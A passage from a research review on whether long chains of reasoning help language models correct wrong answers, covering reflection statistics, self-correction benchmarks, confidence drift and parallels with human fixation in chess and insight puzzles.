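1/√(2π(σ_r² + σ_π²)) × exp(−(μ_r − μ_π)² / (2(σ_r² + σ_π²))).

If the typical answer is wrong, some spread helps because more answers land near the correct one. The average reward peaks when σ_r² + σ_π² equals (μ_r − μ_π)², and beyond that point too many answers land far from the correct one. If the typical answer is already right, any extra spread lowers the average reward.

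The researchers conclude that the early gain is an illusion caused by randomness. That seems unlikely for math problems, where a nearly correct number earns no credit. More varied answers would rarely be right by chance, so the five-point gain probably came at least partly from successful checking.

The decline is easier to believe, but it comes from an unusual situation. The model would have stopped after 385 tokens on average but was made to write about 40 times as much. At the point where it would have stopped, its answer was right more than four times as often as it was wrong, so further reasoning could spoil far more answers than it could fix. Chains that become long because the model has not yet found an answer may behave quite differently.

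### How errors could grow from step to step

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer a theory of how reasoning can make an error grow. They treat each step as asking a smaller question, answering it and adjusting the current belief about the solution. If eₖ is the error in that belief after step k, then

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ.

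Here γₖ, between 0 and 1, is how far the model adjusts its belief, and εₖ is random error in answering the smaller question. The most important term is αₖ, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how well the question targets what is still wrong. The table shows how an initial error changes over five steps if γ is 0.5 and there is no random error.

| α | Each step multiplies the error by | Error left after five steps |
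|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 8% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| −0.4 | 1.2 | 249% |

A wrong commitment would affect later steps by lowering α. If each new question rests on the false assumption, α is near zero and further steps leave the error unchanged. If the questions lead the model further astray, α is negative and each step makes the error worse. The same number of steps can therefore help or harm, depending on what they examine.

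Jin and colleagues also derive an ideal chain length, because they conclude that the average squared error first falls and then rises. The formula above doesn't produce this pattern by itself. If the steps are independent and, on average, equally well targeted and equally noisy throughout, the expected squared error moves in one direction only. With α at 0.8, γ at 0.5, a random error with variance 1 and a starting squared error of 10, it falls to 3.85, 1.64, 0.84 and 0.55 over the first four steps, then levels off at 0.39. It can turn upward only if later steps are worse than earlier ones, so length alone would not be enough to cause harm.

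Length also had a small role in their experiments. Models read records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games with secretly altered rules and had to work out the rules. Reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones on the hidden rules. On one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the version of DeepSeek-R1 in the study had only 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

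Two people then classified the failures of three reasoning models. Mistakes in answering the smaller questions made up 79–95% of the failures, depending on the model and game. The most common mistake was doing arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as card suits or chess pieces. Stopping too early or too late accounted for less than 8% of failures for every model and game. These figures come only from failures, but they point to bad steps much more than to long chains.

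### Why more thinking goes with both higher and lower scores

Ding and colleagues' spatial puzzles provide newer evidence, including from closed models. Most developers now let users set how much effort a model puts into reasoning, and the researchers ran four models on the same 125 puzzles at every available setting.

| Model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Rose from 29.6% to 74.4% |
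| GPT-6 Sol | Rose from 28.8% to 52.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rose from 67.2% to 83.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Stayed between 29.6% and 33.6% |

More effort clearly helped three of the four models. Scores for the fourth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, varied no more than chance would produce with 125 puzzles. No model got substantially worse, whereas we would expect them to if length were generally harmful.

Yet when the researchers compared ten models at medium effort, those that wrote more reasoning tended to solve fewer puzzles. The correlation between success and the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens was −0.75, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1% of the puzzles with an average of 319 reasoning tokens per attempt. Kimi K3, which has no medium setting and ran at high, solved 32.0% with an average of 24,015.

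Both results can be true because the first compares a model with itself and the second compares it with other models. Suppose a strong model solves 70% of puzzles with 300 tokens and 80% with 1,200, while a weak one solves 25% with 12,000 and 35% with 48,000. Each gains ten points from using four times as many tokens. But whichever settings are compared between the two, the model that uses more tokens solves fewer puzzles because it is weaker.

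There is also a theoretical reason to expect stronger models to need less text. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives an ideal chain length that is inversely proportional to how much of a task's structure the model captures internally. The ideal length can therefore rise with the problem's difficulty and fall with the model's ability, so a long chain may mean only that the problem was hard for that model.

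Ding and colleagues suggest that stronger models also distribute their reasoning better, writing more on harder puzzles. GPT-6 Astra wrote 2.3 times as much on the hardest quarter of the puzzles as on the easiest, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max wrote at most 1.07 times as much. Across the ten models, the correlation between this ratio and success was 0.82.

Claude Sonnet 5.5's results complicate this explanation. At medium effort it wrote barely more on hard puzzles than on easy ones, yet it gained more from extra effort than any other model in the test. Gemini 3.8 Flash spread its reasoning just as evenly and gained nothing from extra effort. It may have kept returning to its first interpretation of each puzzle, or it may have misread the screenshots in ways that more reasoning couldn't fix. The success rates can't distinguish between these possibilities.

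## Whether reconsidering corrects wrong answers

More effort raised the scores of three of the four models on Ding and colleagues' puzzles, but the scores don't show whether the models reached better first answers or corrected wrong ones. Self-correction means replacing one's own wrong answer with a right one without outside feedback. In a long chain, it can happen during reflection, which is the text a model writes between its first candidate answer and its final one.

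### Results from before reasoning models

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse when they tried. This contradicted several earlier studies in which models had improved their work by reviewing it.

A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, explained much of the disagreement. Some studies that reported successful self-correction had used the correct answer to decide when a model should stop revising, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Others had given the model a poor prompt for its first attempt and a good one for the revision. After excluding these studies, the survey found no major study that showed a prompted model reliably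 correcting itself on general tasks.

The exceptions were tasks in which checking is much easier than solving. A model that has listed politicians born in New York, for example, can check the names one at a time. Models could also improve their answers when they had reliable feedback, such as the result of running a program. The hard part was finding the mistake. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later survey, still calls the quality of feedback the main bottleneck, and notes that a model can't get a fact it lacks by reviewing its own answer.

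Most of these studies prompted ordinary models to reconsider their answers. Reasoning models do this without being prompted, and their training rewards it when it leads to a right answer, so they might be better at it.

### What reflection changes

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested whether reconsidering corrects wrong answers in eight open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 chains from each model on five sets of math problems. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked every line that stated a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of these labels.

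In over 90% of cases, the next candidate answer matched the one before it. Usually, under 2% of these steps changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection used 16.8–47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but added only 1.4–3.5 percentage points to accuracy.

These figures make reflection look less useful than it is, because the 90% includes correct answers that the models rightly kept. Repeated answers within a chain also inflate the 90%. Suppose a model writes 100 chains with five candidate answers each, which makes 400 steps from one candidate to the next. If 80 chains start with a correct answer and reflection corrects five of the other 20, the model has fixed a quarter of its errors, but only 1.25% of the steps are corrections.

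A better measure divides the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.7%, so reflection corrected a net 3.5 / 18.8 = 19% of its wrong first answers. The figure is net because it subtracts right answers that the model changed to wrong ones. Across the eight models, the net share corrected ranged from 7% to 19%. The table gives averages over the eight models, calculated from the published results.

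| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of wrong first answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC (another high-school contest) | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| MATH-500 (easier problems) | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

The 42% for MATH-500 is the least reliable number here. Human checkers rejected about 6% of the labels, and only 9% of first answers on MATH-500 were labeled wrong, so some apparent repairs may be labeling mistakes.

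Kang and colleagues also trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first answer, which provides a rough check on the labels. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, implying that reflection normally corrects 20% of the model's wrong first answers, close to the 19% from the labels. On AIME 2024, though, stopping lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, while according to the labels reflection adds only 0.4 points. Either reflection helps more on hard problems than the table suggests, or the detector sometimes stopped the model at a number that wasn't an answer.

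The researchers propose stopping early to save tokens. Stopping at the first answer saved 30% of tokens but raised the share of wrong answers from 15.3% to 19.1%. Models could probably make better use of those tokens, since they rechecked most on MATH-500, where they had the least to correct. They gave an average of 5.6 candidate answers per chain there, compared with 3.7 on AIME 2024.

### The risk to right answers

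Reconsidering can turn right answers into wrong ones as well. If A is the share of answers that are right at first, R the share of wrong answers repaired and H the share of right answers lost, accuracy changes by

(1 − A) × R − A × H.

Reconsidering raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy, A, is below R / (R + H), where R is the fraction of wrong answers it corrects and H is the fraction of right answers it changes to wrong ones. A model that is usually right has few wrong answers to correct and many right answers to lose, so even a small H can cancel out a much larger R.

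Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates by having open-weight models answer a question and then review their answer without new information. The table's last column uses the two rates to calculate the initial accuracy above which a second pass would do more harm than good. The last three models are reasoning models.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost | Break-even accuracy |
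|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school math | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, grade-school math | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, causal inference | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, causal inference | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 89% |

Llama-3.1-70B repaired more than a third of its errors but still ended up slightly less accurate, because its initial accuracy was already above its break-even point. The reasoning models in the table did well, repairing between a quarter and a half of their errors and losing few right answers.

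Some of these repairs may come from completing an unfinished first attempt. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 1,024 tokens for its reasoning on grade-school math, and about half of its first attempts ran out before they were done. A second pass gives such a model more tokens as well as a chance to reconsider. Even so, on that task it repaired 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong.

Across 29 models and three tasks, a second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations. This happened most often on the reading questions, which fits the argument in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) that the effect of self-correction may depend on the task. The wording of the instructions also mattered on the reading questions, where instructions that pushed models harder to change their answers produced more new errors than corrections.

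### Changes of strategy

A model can also correct itself before it has any answer, by dropping a strategy that isn't working. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* examined over a million reasoning chains and found such shifts in strategy in about 6.3% of them. In the main model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, 2.6% of chains with a shift reached a correct answer, compared with 16.4% of those without one.

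Most of that gap comes from combining very different tasks. About 83% of the shifts occurred on Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved whether it shifted or not. The tasks look quite different when separated:

| Task | Chains with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Math | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
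| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Differences between problems explain part of the remaining gap. Among attempts at the same math problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. The advantage on crosswords shrank to 3 points, which could be chance. Even the 8 points need not mean that changing strategy did harm, because a model has more reason to change strategy when its chain is already going badly.

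The results also come from weak models. The researchers trained ordinary models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters for at most 1,000 steps, and the main one solved about 35% of MATH-500, while Kang and colleagues' eight models averaged 95%. A check on DeepSeek-R1 adds little evidence because the paper gives conflicting shift rates for it, about 5% in one place and at most 0.25% in another. Spontaneous shifts did little to help the small models, but prompting them to reconsider improved their math.

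### Second attempts that fail the same way

A model may be told that its answer is wrong and still not correct it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a question already in the test. Three language models judged the questions. Each of the eight models was then told which of its questions had failed, explained what was wrong with them and tried again.

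The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. That sounds like successful correction, but simply trying again would have achieved nearly as much. If every attempt had a 23% chance of success, a second try at the failures would bring the total to 1 − 0.77² = 41%. The two versions of the task differed, though:

- When models invented questions from scratch, the share rose from 17% to 28%, slightly less than the 31% expected from a blind second try.
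- When they adapted existing trick questions, it rose from 29% to 60%, compared with an expected 49%.

Reflection may therefore have helped with adapting questions but not with inventing them. The five reasoning models gained about 22 points on average, as did the other three.

When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 75%, because a few kinds of failure were very common, so the real tendency to repeat a mistake was modest. In one case, which resembles the made-up experience in the CAPTCHA study, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly reasoned that the riddle wasn't part of the test, and gave the same justification when it chose the riddle again.

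### Checking the wrong problem

In that experiment, the researchers pointed out the failures. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested whether models could notice and escape bad reasoning on their own. They used five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four kinds of unhelpful text:

- rambling with no content
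- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- a wrong solution to the actual question

Most of the models recognized the first three kinds of text well when asked to judge them. But when the researchers planted the same texts at the start of a chain, accuracy fell for every kind, by up to 92% of its normal level. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls a similar gap the self-correction blind spot.

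The researchers read 30 failures in which the largest model had started with a short piece of reasoning about an unrelated question. In 28 of them, the model kept reasoning about that question. It stopped to re-evaluate at least once in 29 of the 30, but it was checking its work on the wrong problem, much as a model with a false assumption might check the arithmetic that follows from it.

One of the planted texts began answering a question about polynomials by discussing photosynthesis. A model is unlikely to do that on its own, so such texts test how readily models continue whatever they are given. The wrong solutions are more realistic, and models had trouble recognizing the errors in them. Models judged these solutions correctly less often than they could solve the same questions themselves.

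Prompting the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the planted text raised accuracy by 15–34 points when that text was a wrong solution or a complete solution to an altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

### Contexts that suppress checking

How much a model checks its work depends partly on what else is in the prompt. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five models on 400 olympiad-level math problems, presented either alone or after a long passage of Shakespeare.

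| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

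Models reasoned less and made more mistakes when the irrelevant text was present. The text didn't seem to cause confusion. In the chains the researchers read, the model dismissed the passage in one sentence and went on with the problem. Most of the lost text was reflection. In an analysis of Qwen3-32B on easier problems, the part of the chain before the first answer shrank by 12% and the part after it shrank by 36%.

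To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the chain, the researchers took nearly finished chains, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. With only the problem in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning 21% of the time. When 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the problem, that rose to 46%, and the model wrote "wait" about half as often.

Some of the missing checks would have been useful. When the researchers removed the Shakespeare passage and added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the chains the models had written after reading it, Gemma's accuracy recovered to 71.8%, almost its normal level, but Qwen3.5-27B's recovered only to 69.3%. With the passage left in, both gained about one percentage point. Reflection can evidently repair errors on hard problems, at least for some models, but irrelevant text makes checks both rarer and less effective.

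Additional checking is not always effective, either. The researchers trained a smaller model, Olmo-3-7B, to keep reasoning at length despite irrelevant text. After 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, the trained model's reasoning chains were nearly as long as usual, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%. Before the training, the same conversation had lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 89.1%.

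### Confidence along the chain

A model that grows more confident as it writes, whether or not it is right, may stop checking too soon. Rodionov and colleagues had Qwen3-32B rate its confidence in partial solutions that had been written without irrelevant text in the prompt. It gave the highest rating to 62% of them when the problem was presented alone, and to 90% when irrelevant text came first. The solutions were identical, so the ratings must partly reflect something other than the quality of the reasoning.

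*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measured Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence by cutting its reasoning chains at successive points and calculating the probability that the model would give its eventual answer if it had to answer there. This probability rose at about the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Some rise is inevitable, since the model will usually repeat an answer it has already written down. The study subtracted each answer's starting probability, so it compared only the increases, and right answers may still have had higher confidence throughout.

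Stronger models show some of this as well. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that when models got a question wrong at every level of reasoning effort, they became more confident in their wrong answers as they reasoned more. Between low and high effort, calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini but by only 2 for a Claude model.

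Reconsidering may be especially unlikely to correct wrong answers to factual questions, because thinking longer can't supply a missing fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-OSS-20B went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", although the date was wrong. With more reasoning, false answers tended to appear earlier in the chain and recur more often, frequently with invented details.

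*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a proof that confidence must rise with length if the model fixes its answer at the start. It relies on the claim that later text tends to support the first guess, so the share of supporting text grows. But if each sentence has an 80% chance of supporting the guess, the expected share is 80% whether the model writes ten sentences or a thousand. Confidence would rise for this reason only if later sentences were more likely to support the guess than earlier ones. The proof also assumes that the model never changes its answer, which is the point in dispute.

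### Whether training improves self-correction

Kamoi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that training could teach models to self-correct where prompting could not, though it often took more than 100,000 examples. Zhang cites later work in which reinforcement learning taught models to check and correct their own answers. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several such methods but notes that some leading models still struggled to self-correct.

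*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes earlier work showing that training on examples of corrections can fail in two ways. A model may learn to fix the mistakes it made before training but not the ones it makes afterward, or it may learn to give a good first answer and hardly revise it. In the paper's own experiment, reinforcement learning did not produce self-correction in Korean in models that reasoned poorly in that language. This may be because reinforcement learning can only reward corrections that a model already makes sometimes.

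Kang and colleagues found little benefit from training models on examples of correction. They trained two ordinary models on chains for about 6,000 problems and varied the share of chains in which a wrong answer became right from 0% to 100%. Whatever the share, the chance that the models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one stayed at about 4–6%.

They also compared two reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning. The smaller model's first answers became 7.7 points more accurate, while reflection's contribution grew by only 0.1 points. For the larger model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from better first answers. But reflection added slightly more than before even though there were fewer wrong answers left to correct, so it must have corrected a somewhat larger share of them. The remaining errors were probably also harder to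 correct, which makes even a small rise more impressive.

Rewarding only the final result would be expected to improve first answers. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a more direct way to train correction. It starts from a reasoning chain that is correct up to some point and then goes wrong. Training raises the probability of a next step that corrects the mistake, relative to one that builds on it. This targets recovery because the model starts after the mistake and can't succeed by avoiding it.

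Most of these experiments used open-weight models much weaker than today's best. Closed models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which gained a lot from extra effort on Ding and colleagues' puzzles, may be better at correcting wrong answers, but outsiders can't check this without their full reasoning chains.

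## Whether the causes in models resemble the causes in people

A model that keeps returning to its first answer behaves much like a chess player whose eyes keep returning to the smothered mate. But the two behaviors may have different causes, and a remedy that works on people will work on models only if it acts on a cause they share.

### Attention, memory and representation

Bilalić and colleagues explain mental set by attention. In their account, as in their eye-movement study, the first idea directs people's attention to details that fit it, and those details keep the idea active without people noticing. They see this cycle as the downside of a process that usually saves time. They suspect that it also causes many other biases, such as scientists' attachment to their own theories, but they present this as a hypothesis to test. Even in chess, people can escape this cycle, since Sheridan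 and Reingold's players gradually looked away from a familiar move when it was a blunder.

Another explanation is that a wrong idea blocks the right one in memory. Smith and Blankenship (1989), in *Incubation effects*, gave people picture-and-word puzzles, some with misleading clues. They proposed that retrieving a wrong solution makes the correct one inaccessible. Many later experiments use a test that gives three words and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them. The answer for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" is "cheese", but someone who has thought of "chocolate" may keep coming back to it. According to Gauselmann and Tempel (2024), in *Preventing fixation*, this can happen when misleading ideas are more closely linked to the problem than the solution is, or are more active in memory than the solution.

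If so, people should be less prone to fixation when the right answer is easy to retrieve. *Semantic Accessibility Is Associated with Reduced Experience-Induced Heuristic Fixation* reports that pattern. Repeated practice with a misleading strategy lowered accuracy only on problems whose solutions were weakly linked to the given words.

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson attributes the difficulty to how a person represents the problem. Past experience leads the person to assume unstated rules about which steps are allowed. If the solution breaks one of those rules, the person runs out of ideas, which psychologists call an impasse. *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues, 1999) describes two ways out. The person can drop a rule that doesn't apply or break a familiar pattern into parts.

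The test of this idea used false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which twenty students had to make true by moving one stick. The students had five minutes for each problem and later solved a second set of the same types.

| False equation | Solution | What the solver must realize | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Numbers can change | 40 s | 33 s |
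| I = II + II | I = III − II | Signs can change too | 155 s | 38 s |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | An X can become a V | 140 s | 42 s |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | An equation need not contain a calculation | 300 s (time limit) | 10 s |

Each of these problems takes only one move, so the differences reflect how hard it is to think of that move. The differences disappeared in the second set, which the researchers take as evidence that students don't return to a rule once they have dropped it. However, the researchers gave the solution to anyone who ran out of time, so some students may have just remembered the trick.

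### Errors that add to themselves

The most obvious possible cause in models is that everything a model writes becomes input for what it writes next. One result, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls "self-conditioning", is that a model becomes more likely to make a mistake after seeing its own mistakes in earlier turns. The more errors the researchers inserted into the history, the lower the model's accuracy at turn 100. Larger models were no less susceptible, but this finding comes from models without long reasoning and may not apply to models with it.

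Models also tend to repeat the particular mistakes they have seen. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on GPQA Diamond after putting wrong answers into the conversation, and more than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers. Each question has three wrong options, so a wrong choice made at random would match a third of the time if the conversation contained one of them, and two-thirds of the time if it contained two. But the models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even a wrong one, and sometimes repeated mistakes they would otherwise have been unlikely to make.

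Recognizing the mistake doesn't always help. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models received a flawed draft solution to the 24 Game. Even when a model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, its new attempts still tended to resemble the draft in structure. In these cases, accuracy partly recovered for the Nemotron models, which sometimes did better than with no draft, but it remained much lower for GPT-OSS-20B.

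*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) objects that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from invented histories with no real environment behind them. If an agent has actually deleted the wrong file, the mistake is in its history and the file is also missing, so either could cause its later failures.

Self-conditioning resembles the circle that Bilalić and colleagues describe, because an early idea produces its own support. For the chess players, that support came from overlooking evidence on the board, while for a model it comes from text the model adds to its own input, including false text such as the made-up observations in the CAPTCHA study. Models have a component called attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, but it isn't necessarily the same process as human attention. To show that models have the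 human problem, researchers would need to find that a wrong commitment weakens the influence of details in the question that contradict it.

The memory account fits models somewhat better. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so anything that makes a wrong answer more likely leaves less probability for the other answers.

### Training data that seldom shows corrections

A model may also fail to correct its errors because its training data contains few examples of self-correction. *Self-Correction Bench* tests this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. A model that corrects the user's error but not its own can't lack the knowledge to correct it. In one example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply began with the same statement, it ended the reply there.

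The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school math problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 math solutions with genuine errors by language models. It measures the difference between the two conditions as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

A model that reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 75%. The average across 14 open-weight models without long reasoning was 64.5%.

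Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy after its own errors rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost the same as the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The model could evidently correct the errors, but something had kept it from doing so.

The study points to training data as a cause of the blind spot. In five common collections of ordinary training examples, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that often introduce a correction. In two large collections of reasoning chains, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. In a more direct test, training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 chains that included corrections reduced its average blind spot by 76.0%. The table compares the resulting model with a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from the same starting model with far more data.

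| Type of error | Llama-3.1-8B | After training on 5,306 chains | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 83% | 9% | 49% |
| Planted errors in grade-school math | 97% | 35% | 13% |
| Genuine errors in math solutions | 89% | 21% | 0.5% |

More than 98% of the 5,306 chains were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

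Part of the blind spot may come from the format of a conversation. A model must reply to a user's message, but it can end its turn after its own statement. The two conditions therefore differ in more than who made the error, as the paper acknowledges, and "Wait" may help partly by keeping the model from stopping. The study also found a pattern in two models' internal activity that distinguishes the two conditions. Shifting this pattern toward the one seen with user errors made the models correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" barely changed the pattern, so it seems to work in some other way.

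The blind spot explains much less about errors that models make naturally. In the study, models caught only 4.3–10.8% of their own uncorrected mistakes when these were presented as someone else's. This is a minimum for how many they could have corrected, but it suggests that most natural errors persist for other reasons. A planted error is often easier to spot because the model would never have made it.

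Reasoning models generally had a blind spot near zero, so this cause probably has little to do with lock-in in long chains. But a blind spot near zero only means that a model corrects its own errors about as often as the user's. On the genuine errors, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the right answer about 49% of the time in both cases.

### Training on one successful path

Training can also narrow the range of approaches a model tries. Researchers measure this range with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems on 30% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 30%, and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%. If training makes it always solve six of the problems and never the other four, its pass@1 rises to 60%, but its pass@10 falls to 60% because extra attempts no longer help.

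*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) calls this coverage shrinkage and attributes it partly to "forks in the road", points where several next steps look equally good but the training example shows only the one that worked, without the reason for choosing it. The model then has to rely on accidental features of the problem to predict the choice.

They tested this by training two small models to follow chains of dependencies that start with a fork. When the example solutions ran from start to target, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k for larger k rose and then fell. The models also became highly confident at the fork, whether they chose the right branch or the wrong one. When the solutions ran backward from the target, the models had no choice to make, and their scores quickly became nearly perfect and stayed there.

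Backward solutions may just be easier to learn, so the experiment with math problems is more convincing. Half of the example solutions used ordinary language and half used Python code. The model's chance of success over many attempts eventually fell sharply when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but hardly fell when each problem came with both. The overall mix was the same, so the difference came from whether the model saw more than one way to solve the same problem.

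Nguyen and colleagues recovered some of the lost approaches, without further training, by making the model vary the first tokens of its solutions. Coverage shrinkage is a closer parallel to mental set than self-conditioning is. Luchins's practice problems likewise showed people that a formula worked but not when to use it, and the chess experts could still find the shorter mate once the familiar one was impossible. However, the parallel is mostly with how a person arrives at the first idea, because coverage shrinkage better explains why a model starts with the same approach each time than why it stays with a failing one.

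### Answers that a model reaches before it states them

The chess players said they were looking for alternatives, but their eye movements showed otherwise. Researchers can make a similar comparison in models with a probe, a small program trained to predict something, such as the final answer, from the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. If a probe can predict the answer long before the text reaches a conclusion, the text in between may have little effect on the answer.

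In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B partway through their reasoning chains. They also cut chains short to force an answer, and had another model judge from the text alone whether the chain had settled on one. On MMLU, whose fairly easy questions mostly require recall, the probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the text revealed it. On the much harder GPQA Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually, though the two sets differed less for GPT-OSS-120B. Backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the predicted answer shifted substantially, which suggests that it usually reflects real uncertainty.

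*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models typically make several temporary guesses before settling abruptly on an answer, often in a single step. The rest of the chain leaves the probability of that answer unchanged. Stopping the chain once the model had settled shortened it by up to 55% with little effect on accuracy.

Neither result by itself shows fixation, because someone who knows the capital of France also has the answer before explaining it. The important cases are the ones where the early answer is wrong, but the overall figures combine them with the many where it is right.

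A model can decide even earlier when it is choosing an action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would use an outside tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning tokens. When they altered the internal signal for this decision, the behavior flipped in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and test. The model then often wrote a justification for the new decision instead of resisting it. These justifications are the closest match to the chess players' sincere but mistaken reports, and the intervention provides stronger evidence than prediction alone. But choosing whether to use a tool is much simpler than solving a math problem.

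Small models seem to need their reasoning chains to solve math problems. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after each step of grade-school problems. After the first step, the models had the answer to less than 5% of the problems they eventually solved. But when they were given a completed chain, they tended to copy the answer written in it without retracing the reasoning. That may help explain why Liao and colleagues' models often accepted a finished solution with one altered number.

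*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used a probe of a model's internal state after the first step to predict whether its chain would fail. Given one successful and one failed chain, the probe rated the failed one as more likely to fail 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper describes the model as knowing that it will fail, but the probe could have detected only that the problem was hard. Comparing successful and failed chains on the same problem would rule this out.

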